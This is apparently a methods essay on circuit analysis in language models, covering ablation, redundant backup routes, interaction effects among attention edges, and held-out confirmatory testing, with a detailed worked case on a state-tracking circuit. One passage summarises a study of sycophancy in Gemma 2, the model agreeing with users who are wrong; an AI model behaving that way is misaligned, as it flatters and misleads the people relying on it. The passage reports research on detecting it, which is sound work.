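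The results outside this circuit are weaker. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of each head's repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.123. The researchers then used the method to complete circuits of induction heads in eight other models from six families. The selected heads beat random heads in all eight models. They beat a stronger control, the next induction heads in the same model, in five of the eight, which is about what chance would produce.

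### When there is no starting set

Conditional co-ablation requires part of the circuit to be known already. Wang and colleagues could identify the name movers because they had large direct effects on the output. In a distributed circuit, every component may look equally minor.

Using each component in turn as the starting set amounts to testing all 703 pairs, which would find the two-way OR. Finding a three-way OR requires starting sets of two, which amounts to testing all 8,436 triples. One of the tasks that Shih and colleagues studied has a route through four edges, and testing every set of four would take 73,815 runs.

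The score also can't detect a purely additive circuit. If ten components each contribute a tenth of the signal, removing some of them doesn't change the effect of the others, so they all score zero. Ranked cumulative ablation handles this case better because the damage rises steadily as more components are removed.

### Twenty edges in four language models

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) used ranked cumulative ablation to study how models distinguish living from non-living things. The prompts come in pairs such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or event. The metric is the model's average raw score for about 450 nouns for people, minus its average for a similar number of nouns for things and events.

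They ranked the edges by a gradient averaged along a path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Averaging can detect backup routes that an ordinary gradient misses. If both senders of the toy OR gate rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises during the first half of the path and stays flat during the second. Each sender's average gradient is therefore 0.5, even though its gradient at the end of the path is 0.

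The researchers ablated larger and larger sets of edges from the top of this ranking, replacing the edges' signals with those from the other prompt in the pair. The table gives the faithfulness after they ablated 20 edges. A value of 1 means that the model separates the two prompts as well as it did before ablation, and 0 means that it does not separate them at all.

| Model | Top 20 edges | Most damaging group of 20 from ranks 21–200 | Most damaging of 100 random groups from the same ranks |
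|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

The controls rule out the possibility that any 20 high-ranking edges would have done as much damage. But the top 20 are only a small part of the circuit, which needed 1,342 edges in GPT-2 small and 16,806 in Llama to reach 85 percent faithfulness.

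Punzo and colleagues then looked for a backup circuit by deleting the top 20 edges and repeating the search on what was left. The best circuits they found had a faithfulness of 0.016 to 0.056. When they deleted the entire 85 percent circuit before searching, the best faithfulness fell below 0.001. They take this as evidence against a compact backup, but accept that the search could miss a much larger, more spread-out one.

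The repeated search adds less than it seems to. With the top 20 edges removed, the whole remaining network has a faithfulness of 0.014 to 0.056. A circuit inside that network could have much higher faithfulness only if the other remaining edges were reducing it, so the search had little chance of finding one.

The ablated edges may also come before the point where spare routes divide. The two prompts differ only in the verb, and the edge from the input to the first MLP was among the highest-scoring in every model. If that edge is among the 20, ablating it could remove information about the verb from every route through the first MLP. Two parallel routes in later layers would then fail together and look like a single route. Researchers could check this by leaving the early edges intact and ablating only later ones.

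### Redundant or irrelevant

The opposite result is harder to interpret. Kendiukhov ranked the 324 attention heads of Geneformer by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes, then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero. The score measures how well the model's attention predicts which genes change when an experimenter turns down a particular gene. Random guessing would score 0.5.

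| Heads ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |

Ablating the top-ranked sets of heads never lowered the score significantly, although ablating 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov attributes this to redundancy spread across the whole network. The results fit another explanation equally well, which is that the top-ranked heads resemble a map of gene regulation but may play no part in the prediction. The effect of ablating random heads was also erratic, since ablating 50 changed the score by only 0.0002.

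A third possibility is that some of the ablations could not have changed the score. The baseline of 0.704 is the figure the paper gives for the attention in layer 13. If the score is read there, ablating anything after that point cannot affect it. That would explain why ablating all of layer 14 or removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 did not change the score at all, whereas removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it. Kendiukhov showed that the ablations changed the model's internal states and outputs, but those changes may have come after the point where the score is read. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that no decisive positive control shows that the methods can recover known regulatory links in a realistic setting.

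Researchers first need an ablation that is known to destroy the behaviour, because a flat result means nothing if the test cannot register damage. After that, these experiments separate a spare route from an irrelevant component:

| Experiment | Spare route | Irrelevant component |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate it alone | No damage | No damage |
| Ablate it after all the other routes but one | No damage | No damage |
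| Ablate it after all the other routes | Damage, if any behaviour was left | No damage |
| Ablate all the routes, then let it run again | Behaviour returns | No change |

In the last experiment, the component has to run freely, because inserting its output from the intact model would miss a backup that was dormant in that model. Large joint ablations also need a comparison with random sets of the same size, since removing enough of any network will break it.

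*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) combined ablation with a related test, adding a signal to a run that lacked it. The paper studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, in the language model Gemma 2. For each of three styles of sycophancy, it identified a few directions in the model's activations that distinguish that style from neutral behaviour. Adding these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the shift in behaviour for one style, 86 percent for another and 40 percent for the third. Removing them from a sycophantic run had less than 7 percent of the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

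Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes sycophancy redundantly. The first result shows that the model responds to these directions, but not that it normally relies on them. They removed the directions only at the last token and in one layer at a time, so later attention heads could have copied the same information from earlier tokens. Removing the directions at every token and in several layers at once would show whether the information at earlier tokens was sustaining the behaviour.

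## A worked case: from current state and move to next state

*Do Models Read What They Write?* (Shih et al., 2026) shows how differently a network can carry out two similar computations. Shih and colleagues trained a language model to track a state, fine-tuning a separate copy on each of two closely related tasks. Cutting the layer-22 attention edge removes almost all of the measured effect in one copy but only about a quarter in the other, where cutting three more edges raises the figure to about two thirds. The results cover enough combinations of the four edges to suggest which ones can substitute for each other.

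### Two tasks where order matters

The first task uses quaternions, which extend the real numbers with three units, i, j and k, that each square to −1. The task's eight states are 1, i, j, k and their negatives. It starts at 1, and each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, −i, j or −j. The order of moves matters, since applying j and then i gives ij = k, while applying i and then j gives ji = −k.

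Both orders lead to k, but with opposite signs. Shih and colleagues split each state into a visible part, which is 1, i, j or k, and a bit for the sign. A model can get the visible part right just by counting the moves of each kind, but it must track their order to get the sign right.

The second task uses the eight symmetries of a square (the dihedral group). The moves are a quarter turn (r), a three-quarter turn (r³), and two differently named moves that both apply the same reflection (s). Two states that differ by a half turn (r²) have the same visible part, and a bit again distinguishes them. Order matters here too, because rs and sr differ by a half turn.

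The bit plays the same role in both tasks, so we call it the sign bit in both. Shih and colleagues call it the phase bit or the hidden bit, although the model prints it.

| Letter for the visible part | Quaternion if the sign bit is P | Quaternion if it is R | Symmetry if the sign bit is P | Symmetry if it is R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | −1 | No change | r² |
| F | i | −i | r | r³ |
| J | j | −j | s | r²s |
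| M | −k | k | r³s | rs |

The model is given only the letters. It takes a list of moves and then outputs each state as a pair of letters, so k appears as M R and −k as M P. The labels in the last row are reversed relative to the other rows, but this makes no difference because changing the second letter always changes the sign.

The two tasks differ in when the sign bit changes. In the quaternion task, every move flips the bit for exactly two of the four visible parts. In the dihedral task, r and r³ do the same, but s never flips the bit. If all states and moves are equally common, a model that always copied the old bit would be right on half of the quaternion items and three quarters of the dihedral items.

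This probably explains an odd result from before fine-tuning. Shih and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity from a model's activations, to predict the next sign bit. On the original model, the best probe scored 0.54 in the quaternion task and 0.75 in the dihedral task. A probe that found only the current bit would get about the same scores. After fine-tuning, the best probes scored about 0.96 in both tasks.

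### Changing the state inside the model

Shih and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers. For each task, they fine-tuned it on 11,346 examples with one to six moves, where the answer gave the state after every move. They also trained a comparison copy on the same moves with only the final state as the answer.

They wanted to know whether the model computes each new state from the one it has just written. Changing the printed letter would not test this well, because the model would then be reading a different prompt, one whose written state no longer follows from the earlier moves. They left the text alone and changed the model's internal vector for the current sign bit as it entered layer 12:

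z̃ = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here z is the original vector, s is the current state, and s̃ is the state with the same visible part and the opposite sign. The averages μ(s) and μ(s̃) come from separate examples of those two states. The projection Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 directions associated with the sign bit. Attention in layer 12 and above uses the changed vector, while attention in lower layers still uses the original.

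Suppose the current state is j, printed as J P, and the next move is i. The correct next state is ij = k, printed as M R. The edit leaves J P in the text but changes the internal state to −j, and i(−j) = −k. A model that computes from the edited state should write M P instead of M R.

The fine-tuned model did this on 80 percent of quaternion items and 91 percent of dihedral items. The edit did not have this effect in the original model or in the copy trained only on final states. Shih and colleagues repeated the test in a second model, Mistral-7B, and got 93 and 94 percent, but they looked for the circuit only in Qwen.

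The edit reaches full strength with only one direction in the quaternion task and two in the dihedral task, out of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions. So the model stores the bit compactly in both tasks, even though the computation from the bit to the next state is much more distributed in one of them.

### What a score of zero means

Shih and colleagues use a score called counterfactual-update selectivity (CUS), which is the share of items that follow the edited state minus the share that follow the original.

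The two states always lead to opposite next signs. In the quaternion task, −1 commutes with everything, so for any move m and state s

m(−s) = −(ms)

Flipping the current sign therefore flips the next sign, whatever the move. The same argument works in the dihedral task with r² in place of −1, because a half turn also commutes with every symmetry of the square. If R is the share of items that follow the edited state, and the model always answers with one of the two sign letters, the remaining 1 − R follow the original. This gives

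CUS = R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1

| Behaviour after the edit | R | CUS |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the edited state | 1 | +1 |
| Guesses the sign | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always follows the original state | 0 | −1 |

A model unaffected by the edit would therefore score close to −1. In practice, random edits of the same kind gave an R of about 0.02, which corresponds to a CUS of −0.96.

When cutting the layer-22 edge lowered CUS to 0.035 in the quaternion task, the model output the two signs about equally often rather than going back to the original state. This could happen if the model had no usable information about the current sign, or if it had conflicting information that roughly cancelled out.

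A high CUS also doesn't show whether the edit makes the model compute from the opposite state or simply pushes it towards P or towards R. Shih and colleagues tested this by changing the next move while keeping the edited state fixed. The model's answer changed with the move about as the rule requires, with a gap of 0.57 between the right move and the alternative in the quaternion task and 0.68 in the dihedral task. A constant push towards one letter would give a gap of zero.

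Another test gave the model the internal state from a different prompt, where the next move led to the opposite sign. The model still followed the move in its own prompt on 80 percent of quaternion items and 90 percent of dihedral items. If the state had already contained the other prompt's answer, the model might have copied that answer instead.

### The scan of 38 candidates

Shih and colleagues next asked how the edited bit reaches the readout for the next sign. They ablated 38 candidates one at a time. Of these, 32 were attention edges into the readout in layers 12 to 27. An edge is the attention from one token to another in a single layer. The count matches two edges in each of these 16 layers, one from the current sign bit and one from the move. The other six candidates were bands of layers in which they disabled the changes made by fine-tuning.

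Cutting the layer-22 edge from the sign bit removed the most CUS in both tasks, 94 percent in the quaternion task and 24 percent in the dihedral task. It also removed the most on a second set of quaternion items, where cutting the runner-up removed 21 percent. Cutting the layer-22 edge from the visible part barely changed the quaternion score.

The same edge appearing at the top of both lists is informative because the two copies were fine-tuned separately. Both started from the same pretrained model, so fine-tuning may have built on an attention head that was already good at copying information between these positions. That route seems to be enough to explain the edit in the quaternion task, but in the dihedral task the model can use something else when that route is unavailable.

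### Adding edges one at a time

For the dihedral task, Shih and colleagues chose four edges and ablated them in nested sets. The table gives the results on one set of 400 items, including the share that follow the edited bit, which is calculated from CUS.

| Edges cut | CUS | Total reduction | Extra damage | Share following the edited bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | | | 91% |
| Layer 22, sign bit | 0.625 | 24.2% | 0.200 | 81% |
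| + layer 19, move | 0.575 | 30.3% | 0.050 | 79% |
| + layer 25, sign bit | 0.555 | 32.7% | 0.020 | 78% |
| + layer 23, sign bit | 0.265 | 67.9% | 0.290 | 63% |

The second and third cuts do very little, but the fourth does more damage than the first three combined. A researcher who stopped after the third cut because the curve had flattened would have reported a three-edge route that explains a third of the effect.

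The last row shows that cutting the layer 23 edge has a large effect once the other three edges have been cut. Layer 23 may not be the most important edge, though, because the size of each step depends on the order of the cuts. Shih and colleagues also used the items in this table when choosing the four edges. Across ten sets of items, eight of which they did not use for that choice, the average reduction was 68.7 percent.

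### Which edges stand in for each other

Shih and colleagues measured each edge in two other ways on the eight sets of items they had not used to choose the route. They cut the edge alone, and they also compared the damage from cutting all four edges with the damage from cutting only the other three, which is conditional ablation with those three as the starting set. The average CUS was 0.776 before any cut, and cutting all four edges lowered it by 0.532.

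| Edge | Damage when cut alone | Damage when the other three are already cut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, sign bit | 0.212 | 0.346 | +0.134 |
| Layer 19, move | 0.113 | 0.021 | −0.092 |
| Layer 25, sign bit | 0.078 | 0.039 | −0.039 |
| Layer 23, sign bit | 0.069 | 0.258 | +0.189 |

The last column gives the interaction between each edge and the other three as a group. Cutting the layer 23 edge alone does the least damage of the four, but cutting it when the others are missing does almost four times as much. The layer 19 move edge ranks second in damage when each edge is cut alone, but last when the other three are missing.

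These figures also give the damage from every set of three edges, by subtraction. For example, cutting all four edges does damage of 0.532, and layer 19 accounts for 0.021 of this when the other three are already cut. Cutting those three without layer 19 therefore does damage of

0.532 − 0.021 = 0.511

The next table does the same for the other sets and compares each result with the sum of the separate damages.

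| Layers cut | Joint damage | Sum of separate damages | Joint minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 23, 25 | 0.186 | 0.260 | −0.074 |
| 19, 22, 25 | 0.274 | 0.403 | −0.129 |
| 19, 22, 23 | 0.493 | 0.394 | +0.099 |
| 22, 23, 25 | 0.511 | 0.359 | +0.152 |
| 19, 22, 23, 25 | 0.532 | 0.472 | +0.060 |

Cutting edges together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects only when the set includes both layer 22 and layer 23. If either is left out, the effects of the remaining three edges overlap, and cutting them together does less damage than the sum. Layers 22 and 23 both carry the sign bit from the same token to the same readout, and the simplest explanation is that each can partly make up for the loss of the other.

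If so, these two edges may account for most of the four-edge route's effect. Leaving layer 19 out of the cut reduces the damage by 0.021, and leaving out layer 25 reduces it by 0.039. If those reductions added up, cutting only layers 22 and 23 would do damage of about 0.47, nearly 90 percent of the damage from cutting all four. They may not add up, since layers 19 and 25 could also compensate for each other. Shih and colleagues don't report the damage from cutting only layers 22 and 23, which is the most useful experiment missing from the set.

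The four edges form 15 possible sets. The results cover the four single edges, the four sets of three and the full set, but only one of the six pairs. Cutting that pair, layers 22 and 19, did damage of 0.250 in the nested ablation. Measuring all six pairs on the same items would show directly which edges are spare routes and which depend on each other.

The nested ablation follows the ranking of layers by the damage from cutting each one alone, which puts layer 23 last. A greedy search that measured the candidates again after each cut would probably have added layer 23 earlier. With layers 22 and 19 already cut, adding layer 23 brings the damage to 0.493, compared with 0.274 for layer 25.

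Shih and colleagues describe the route as "partly synergistic" because ablating the four edges together does more damage than the sum of their separate damages, although for a pair of edges such an excess suggests spare routes. The excess of 0.060 for all four edges combines a large positive interaction involving layers 22 and 23 with negative ones involving the other two edges. These partly cancel, so the total looks close to additive.

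### How much of this comes from the score

CUS measures only which sign the model chooses, not how strongly the model prefers it. Components whose contributions add together can therefore look like spare routes, as in the earlier example of two heads that add to a margin.

We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by assuming that the preference for the edited sign is normally distributed across items, and that cutting an edge shifts the mean without changing the standard deviation. Each value of R then corresponds to a mean preference, measured in standard deviations.

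| Edges cut | Fall in average preference |
|---|---|
| Layer 22 alone | 0.44 |
| Layer 19 alone | 0.26 |
| Layer 25 alone | 0.18 |
| Layer 23 alone | 0.16 |
| Sum of the four | 1.04 |
| All four together | 0.91 |

On this scale, cutting all four edges together does slightly less damage than the sum of cutting each one separately, so the excess of 0.060 in CUS could come entirely from counting answers. The layer 23 edge still has a special role, but a weaker one. Cutting it lowers the average preference by 0.16 on its own and by 0.37 when the other three edges are already cut, which is a little over twice as much, compared with almost four times when counting answers.

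The bell curve is only an assumption. Repeating the ablations and measuring the difference between the model's raw scores for P and R would avoid it, and would show whether layers 22 and 23 compensate for each other, but not how. The layer-23 edge might carry the same signal whether or not layer 22 is intact, with a later component needing only one copy. Or the head in layer 23 might attend more to the sign bit when the signal from layer 22 is missing. Comparing the attention in layer 23 before and after the layer-22 cut would help distinguish these two explanations.

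### Where the move and the state come together

To compute the next sign, the model has to combine the current state with the move. The ablations show that the layer-22 edge matters for this, but not what information the edge carries. There are two main possibilities.

1. The edge carries the current sign, and later components at the readout combine it with the move.
2. The model combines the sign with the move at the token for the current sign, and the edge carries the result.

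The second is possible because the whole list of moves comes before the states, so the next move is available when the model processes the current sign. CUS cannot distinguish the two because, in both cases, flipping the current bit at layer 12 flips the signal on the edge, and cutting the edge removes the signal.

In the test with states taken from other prompts, the model mostly followed the move in its own prompt. If it had already worked out the next sign by layer 12, the inserted state should have brought the other prompt's answer with it. The model must therefore do at least part of the combining after the point of the edit.

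For the dihedral task, the layer-19 edge from the move to the readout favours the first possibility, since it carries some information about the move directly to the readout. But the model must also get information about the move in some other way, perhaps through the token for the current sign. Without knowing the move, a model could do no better than copy the edited bit, which would be right three quarters of the time, for a CUS of 0.5. Cutting the layer-19 edge alone lowered CUS from 0.776 to 0.663, still well above that limit.

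An experiment could separate the two possibilities by replacing only the signal on the layer-22 edge with the signal from a second prompt that has the same current state but a move leading to the opposite sign. The answer should flip if the edge carries the next sign, but stay the same if it carries the current sign, because the replacement would then be nearly the same as the original.

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models about the size of GPT-2 small on similar tasks, including one whose 60 states are the even rearrangements of five objects. They replaced the output of one head or MLP at a time with its output on a different prompt. Most of the computation of the next state happened in the MLPs in the last layers, and individual attention heads had little effect. The MLP in the final layer accounted for 72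 percent of the increase in the raw score for the correct state.

The format of the traces explains much of the apparent conflict with what Shih and colleagues found. In the models that Zhang and colleagues studied, each state is a single token, and the model predicts the next state from the position of the current one. The state is already at that position, so attention needs to bring only the move. Shih and colleagues write each state as two tokens, and their model predicts the next sign from a later position, so attention has to carry the current sign there. They also searched mainly among attention edges. Their scan did not test individual MLPs, which may well combine the move and the state in their model too.

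In the smaller models too, the attention heads together deliver information that the MLPs need, even though replacing any one head changes little. When Zhang and colleagues blocked all attention from the current move to the position of the previous state, a probe's accuracy at reading the move there fell from above 90 percent to nearly zero.

### The part of the effect that survives

After all four cuts in the dihedral task, CUS is still 0.245 on average, and the model follows the edited bit on about 62 percent of items. About a third of the original effect therefore reaches the readout in some other way.

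The edit changes only one token's vector, starting at layer 12, which leaves two kinds of route from the edited bit to the readout. The readout may get the bit directly from that token in one of the other layers. Cutting most of these edges did little damage in the scan, but the same was true of layer 23, so a small effect doesn't rule them out. The bit may also pass through a token in between, which a list of direct edges would miss.

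Cutting the edges from the sign bit to the readout in layers 12 to 27 at once would show which of these is right. If CUS fell to about zero or below, the missing third would lie in the direct edges. If it stayed clearly positive, the bit would have to be travelling through another token. Cutting at least one random set of four edges also did more damage than cutting the four edges tested here.

With the three sign-bit edges already cut, cutting the layer-19 edge as well lowers CUS by only 0.021. The remaining route therefore does not depend much on that edge and must get most of its information about the move from elsewhere.

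### Accuracy when nothing is edited

An ablation that damaged the model generally would also lower CUS. To check for this, Shih and colleagues report how often the model gives the correct next sign when they have not edited the state. The figures are 0.82 and 0.79 on two sets of quaternion items and about 0.88 on the dihedral items. They describe this behaviour as preserved and list it among the checks on the ablations, which suggests that they measured it with the edges cut. But they give no matching figures for the intact model, so we can't tell how much the cuts reduced accuracy.

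The other results suggest conflicting accuracies for the intact model. After a random edit, it followed the flipped state on only about 2 percent of items, so it must have given the original answer on about 98 percent. An accuracy of 0.82 would be a substantial drop from that. But when the model wrote its own traces, everything up to the edited token was correct in only 46 percent of quaternion traces and 77 percent of dihedral ones. With no more than six moves, as in training, an error rate of 2 percent per state would leave at least 89 percent of traces correct. The observed rates fit better with an intact accuracy of around 0.8 or 0.9.

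This matters most for the quaternion task. If the 0.82 comes from the intact model, the layer-22 edge could be the only important route for the sign, and cutting it could reduce accuracy to chance on ordinary items as well. If the 0.82 comes from the model with the edge cut, the sign must still reach the readout another way, and the edge is much less necessary for ordinary behaviour than the 94 percent suggests.

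Attention below layer 12 could provide such a route. It reads the sign bit before the edit, so it carries the original sign in every run. But it can't be the whole explanation. If those early layers alone kept accuracy at 0.82, they would also pull the model towards the original sign in edited runs, and CUS would fall to about

1 − 2 × 0.82 = −0.64

The measured value was 0.035. Other edges above layer 12 would have to carry the edited sign strongly enough to cancel the original one. In that case, cutting the layer-22 edge brings CUS close to zero because the remaining routes carry opposite signs. Without the edit, those routes would all carry the same sign.

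Two measurements would settle the question. The first is accuracy on the same unedited items with and without the layer-22 edge cut. The second is CUS when the sign bit is edited at the bottom of the network, so that every route carries the same sign, and the layer-22 edge is cut again. If CUS still falls to zero, the edge is necessary for using the current sign. If it stays high, the quaternion task has spare routes too, and editing at layer 12 hid them.

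## Testing a circuit on data not used to choose it

Researchers usually pick a circuit because ablating it did a lot of damage. Part of that damage may be due to chance, so the circuit tends to look more important on the selection data than on new data. To find out how important it is, researchers have to keep the circuit unchanged and test it again on new items. Shih and colleagues did this for the four-edge route in the dihedral task.

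### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose that several edges all have a true damage of 0.10. On any one set of items, each edge's measured damage comes out either 0.04 too high or 0.04 too low, with equal probability. A researcher who measures two edges and keeps the one with the larger figure will see 0.14 unless both measurements came out low, which happens a quarter of the time:

winner's average damage = ¾ × 0.14 + ¼ × 0.06 = 0.12

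| Edges measured | Winner's average damage on the selection data | Winner's average damage on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.140 | 0.100 |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives choosing the model features with the highest importance scores as one example.

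The bias is large only when the candidates do similar damage. An edge with a true damage of 0.30 would always beat the others in this example, so its measured damage would be right on average. The layer-22 edge in the quaternion task was similarly far ahead of every other candidate. In the dihedral task, by contrast, the layer-25 and layer-23 edges differed by only 0.009 in the damage they did when cut alone. On 400 items, the standard error of each figure is about 0.02, so another sample could easily reverse their order.

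The usual remedy is to choose the winner on one part of the data and measure it on the rest. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that this removes the bias but leaves fewer items for each step, which widens the confidence interval and makes choosing the wrong winner more likely. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the two parts and averaging the results. But with circuits, the two parts may yield different sets of edges, and the average then measures the search procedure's performance instead of any one circuit's.

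*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of these methods, points out that splitting the data works even if the researcher chose informally, by browsing the selection data, following hunches and changing methods. Splitting fails if the second part of the data has no information about the chosen candidate, as when each candidate is measured only once. Circuit researchers rarely have this problem because they can test any edge on any prompt.

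### Choose, freeze, test

A test on fresh data has five steps:

1. Choose the circuit on the selection data.
2. Freeze the exact edges, the replacement values and the score.
3. Decide which results will count as success, which controls to run and how many fresh sets of items to use.
4. Run the test on confirmatory data.
5. Report every set of items, including those that went badly.

The search settings also need to be chosen on separate data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) chose the pruning threshold on a control set of prompts, then kept it fixed while searching for 75 circuits and scoring each on 225 test items. Senthil Kumar used 2,000 examples for training, 2,000 for choosing circuits and 1,000 for a final test set that he used only once. All 96 chosen circuits came within 0.05 of the original model's accuracy on the data used to choose them, but only 91 did on the final test set.

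Setting criteria in advance matters most when a result falls just short of them. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes an experiment on how a Qwen model copies a value from its prompt. The plan required the model to pick the right value among three candidates on 95 percent of prompts. It did so on 92.97 percent, so the researchers stopped before looking at any ablation results. They then designed a second experiment using only prompts the model already got right by a clear margin, and divided those prompts among discovery, confirmation and final testing by a rule that did not use the model's scores. The results of the second experiment therefore apply to a narrower set of prompts. On unfiltered prompts, the model produced the desired word only 24 percent of the time when its output was not limited to the candidates.

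*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim has failed if it misses a numerical threshold set beforehand, and that its author cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one. Shih and colleagues followed this practice in a test where the model generated its own sequence of states. They had required the edited state to determine the next one on at least 70 percent of items. The dihedral model reached 90 percent, but the quaternion model reached only 66 percent, which they reported as a failure.

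Readers usually have to trust that the criteria were set before the final test. *ObserverBench* recorded its plan in a private code repository and acknowledges that this is weaker than registering it with an independent body. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) automatically checked its files, software versions and analysis rules before opening the final evaluation data. It had already dropped two candidate interventions and did not bring them back as confirmatory results.

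A paper can contain both confirmatory and exploratory analyses if it labels them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives each analysis one of four labels: pre-registered, planned after earlier results but before its own, exploratory, or pilot. Shih and colleagues similarly distinguish the damage from the four-edge route, which is a confirmatory result, from the comparison with random routes and the edge-by-edge measurements, which they ran later as follow-ups. The idea that layers 22 and 23 compensate for each other comes from those follow-ups, so it needs a new test.

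### What "held out" can mean

New data can differ from the selection data in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| What is new | What a successful test supports |
|---|---|
| Items from the same source | The damage was not an accident of the first sample |
| Prompt wording | The circuit serves the task in more than one kind of sentence |
| Training run | The training procedure tends to produce this circuit |
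| Model | Different models do the task in a similar way |

New sentence templates are a harder test of a circuit than new subjects or verbs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how a model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. Inserting the circuit's signals from a sentence with the opposite number moved the model 82 percent of the way to the opposite answer with 13 new subjects, and 85 percent with 36 new pairs of verb forms. The signals also transferred between most sentence templates, but those from the simplest template did not work in the others, although signals from the others worked in it.

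But on the same kind of task in GPT-2 small, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports seven pairs of task variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Three of these pairs differed only in that one variant of the indirect object task replaced names with letter labels. A circuit that passes on new names may therefore fail on a change that a human reader would consider trivial.

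Retraining can change the result too. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) trained three models in each of 25 settings, changing only the random seed, and measured each model's response to an intervention on a scale from 0 to 1. In 13 settings the three models' responses differed by more than 0.3, and in eight the intervention did not push the answer in the same direction for all three. Repeating a run with the same seed gave an identical model, so the differences came from the seed.

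When Shih and colleagues tested the four-edge route, only the items were new. They used the same fine-tuned model and prompt template to choose the edges and to test them, though the template differs from the ones used to train the model. The items also vary little. With eight states and four moves, there are only 32 combinations of current state and next move, so each set of 400 items contains each combination about 12 times. There are only 5,460 sequences of one to six moves, and training used 3,782 of them. If the test sequences are no longer than six moves and exclude the training ones, ten splits of 400 items have to reuse many of the remaining 1,678.

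The splits protect against a lucky sample, but do not show that the route would persist if the wording changed or the model were trained again. They also provide no evidence about other models, because Shih and colleagues did not look for a route in Mistral-7B.

### The four-edge route on ten splits

Shih and colleagues chose the four edges using the scan of single candidates and two selection splits. They then froze the set and tested it on eight more splits, having decided in advance to use ten in total. The table gives the CUS scores for each split.

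| Split | Role | CUS, nothing cut | CUS, route cut | CUS, visible-part edges cut | CUS, off-target edges cut | Reduction from cutting the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selection | 0.825 | 0.265 | 0.835 | 0.820 | 67.9% |
| 1 | Selection | 0.790 | 0.225 | 0.790 | 0.755 | 71.5% |
| 2 | Confirmatory | 0.780 | 0.230 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 70.5% |
| 3 | Confirmatory | 0.725 | 0.230 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 68.3% |
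| 4 | Confirmatory | 0.775 | 0.245 | 0.785 | 0.765 | 68.4% |
| 5 | Confirmatory | 0.795 | 0.235 | 0.795 | 0.780 | 70.4% |
| 6 | Confirmatory | 0.795 | 0.270 | 0.805 | 0.775 | 66.0% |
| 7 | Confirmatory | 0.785 | 0.210 | 0.790 | 0.770 | 73.2% |
| 8 | Confirmatory | 0.780 | 0.290 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 62.8% |
| 9 | Confirmatory | 0.775 | 0.250 | 0.785 | 0.760 | 67.7% |

The average reduction is 69.7 percent on the two selection splits and 68.4 percent on the eight confirmatory splits, so the winner's curse accounts for perhaps only 1 percentage point of the effect. The headline figure of 68.7 percent averages all ten splits, but 68.4 percent is the better estimate because it excludes the selection splits.

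A test on a single split could have led to a different classification. Shih and colleagues call a set's effect "strong" if the reduction is at least 70 percent and "partial" if it is between 40 and 70 percent. They report the route as partial, but four of the ten splits are above 70 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ten-split average runs from 66.9 to 70.4 percent, so the true value could be on either side of the 70 percent threshold.

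### Controls and restoration

The two control columns show that the damage depends on which edges the researchers cut. One control cuts attention from the token for the visible part of the state instead of the token for the sign bit, and this never lowered CUS. The other cuts edges that lead somewhere other than the readout. It never lowered CUS by more than 5 percent, which is within the 20 percent limit the rules set for a matched control.

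The visible-part control is demanding because the model needs the visible part to work out whether a move flips the sign. Cutting the control edges does no harm, so the information must reach the readout by another route. The control edges may still carry useful information, because cutting one of two redundant routes would also do no harm.

Restoration provides much less evidence. Shih and colleagues restored the intact run's signals to the cut edges, and CUS returned to exactly its starting value in all ten splits. This should happen whichever edges they choose, because restoring every cut edge is the same as cutting nothing. The check confirms that the ablation code changed only the intended edges. A more informative version would cut all 32 attention edges in the scan and restore only these four, to test whether the four are sufficient.

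### The lower bar for a set

Shih and colleagues required a reduction of at least 80 percent for a single edge. For a set of edges, they required 70 percent for a strong result and 40 percent for a partial one. They argue that a distributed route shares the effect among its edges, so applying the single-edge threshold would wrongly count the route as a failure.

This is a good reason not to expect 80 percent from each edge, but it doesn't justify an easier target for the whole set. If four edges together carry the signal, cutting all four should remove about as much as cutting one edge that carries it alone. Choosing a set also gives more opportunities for a pass by chance, because there are 35,960 sets of four attention edges but only 32 single edges. The route didn't reach 80 percent in any of the ten splits, so it would fail the single-edge rule in all of them.

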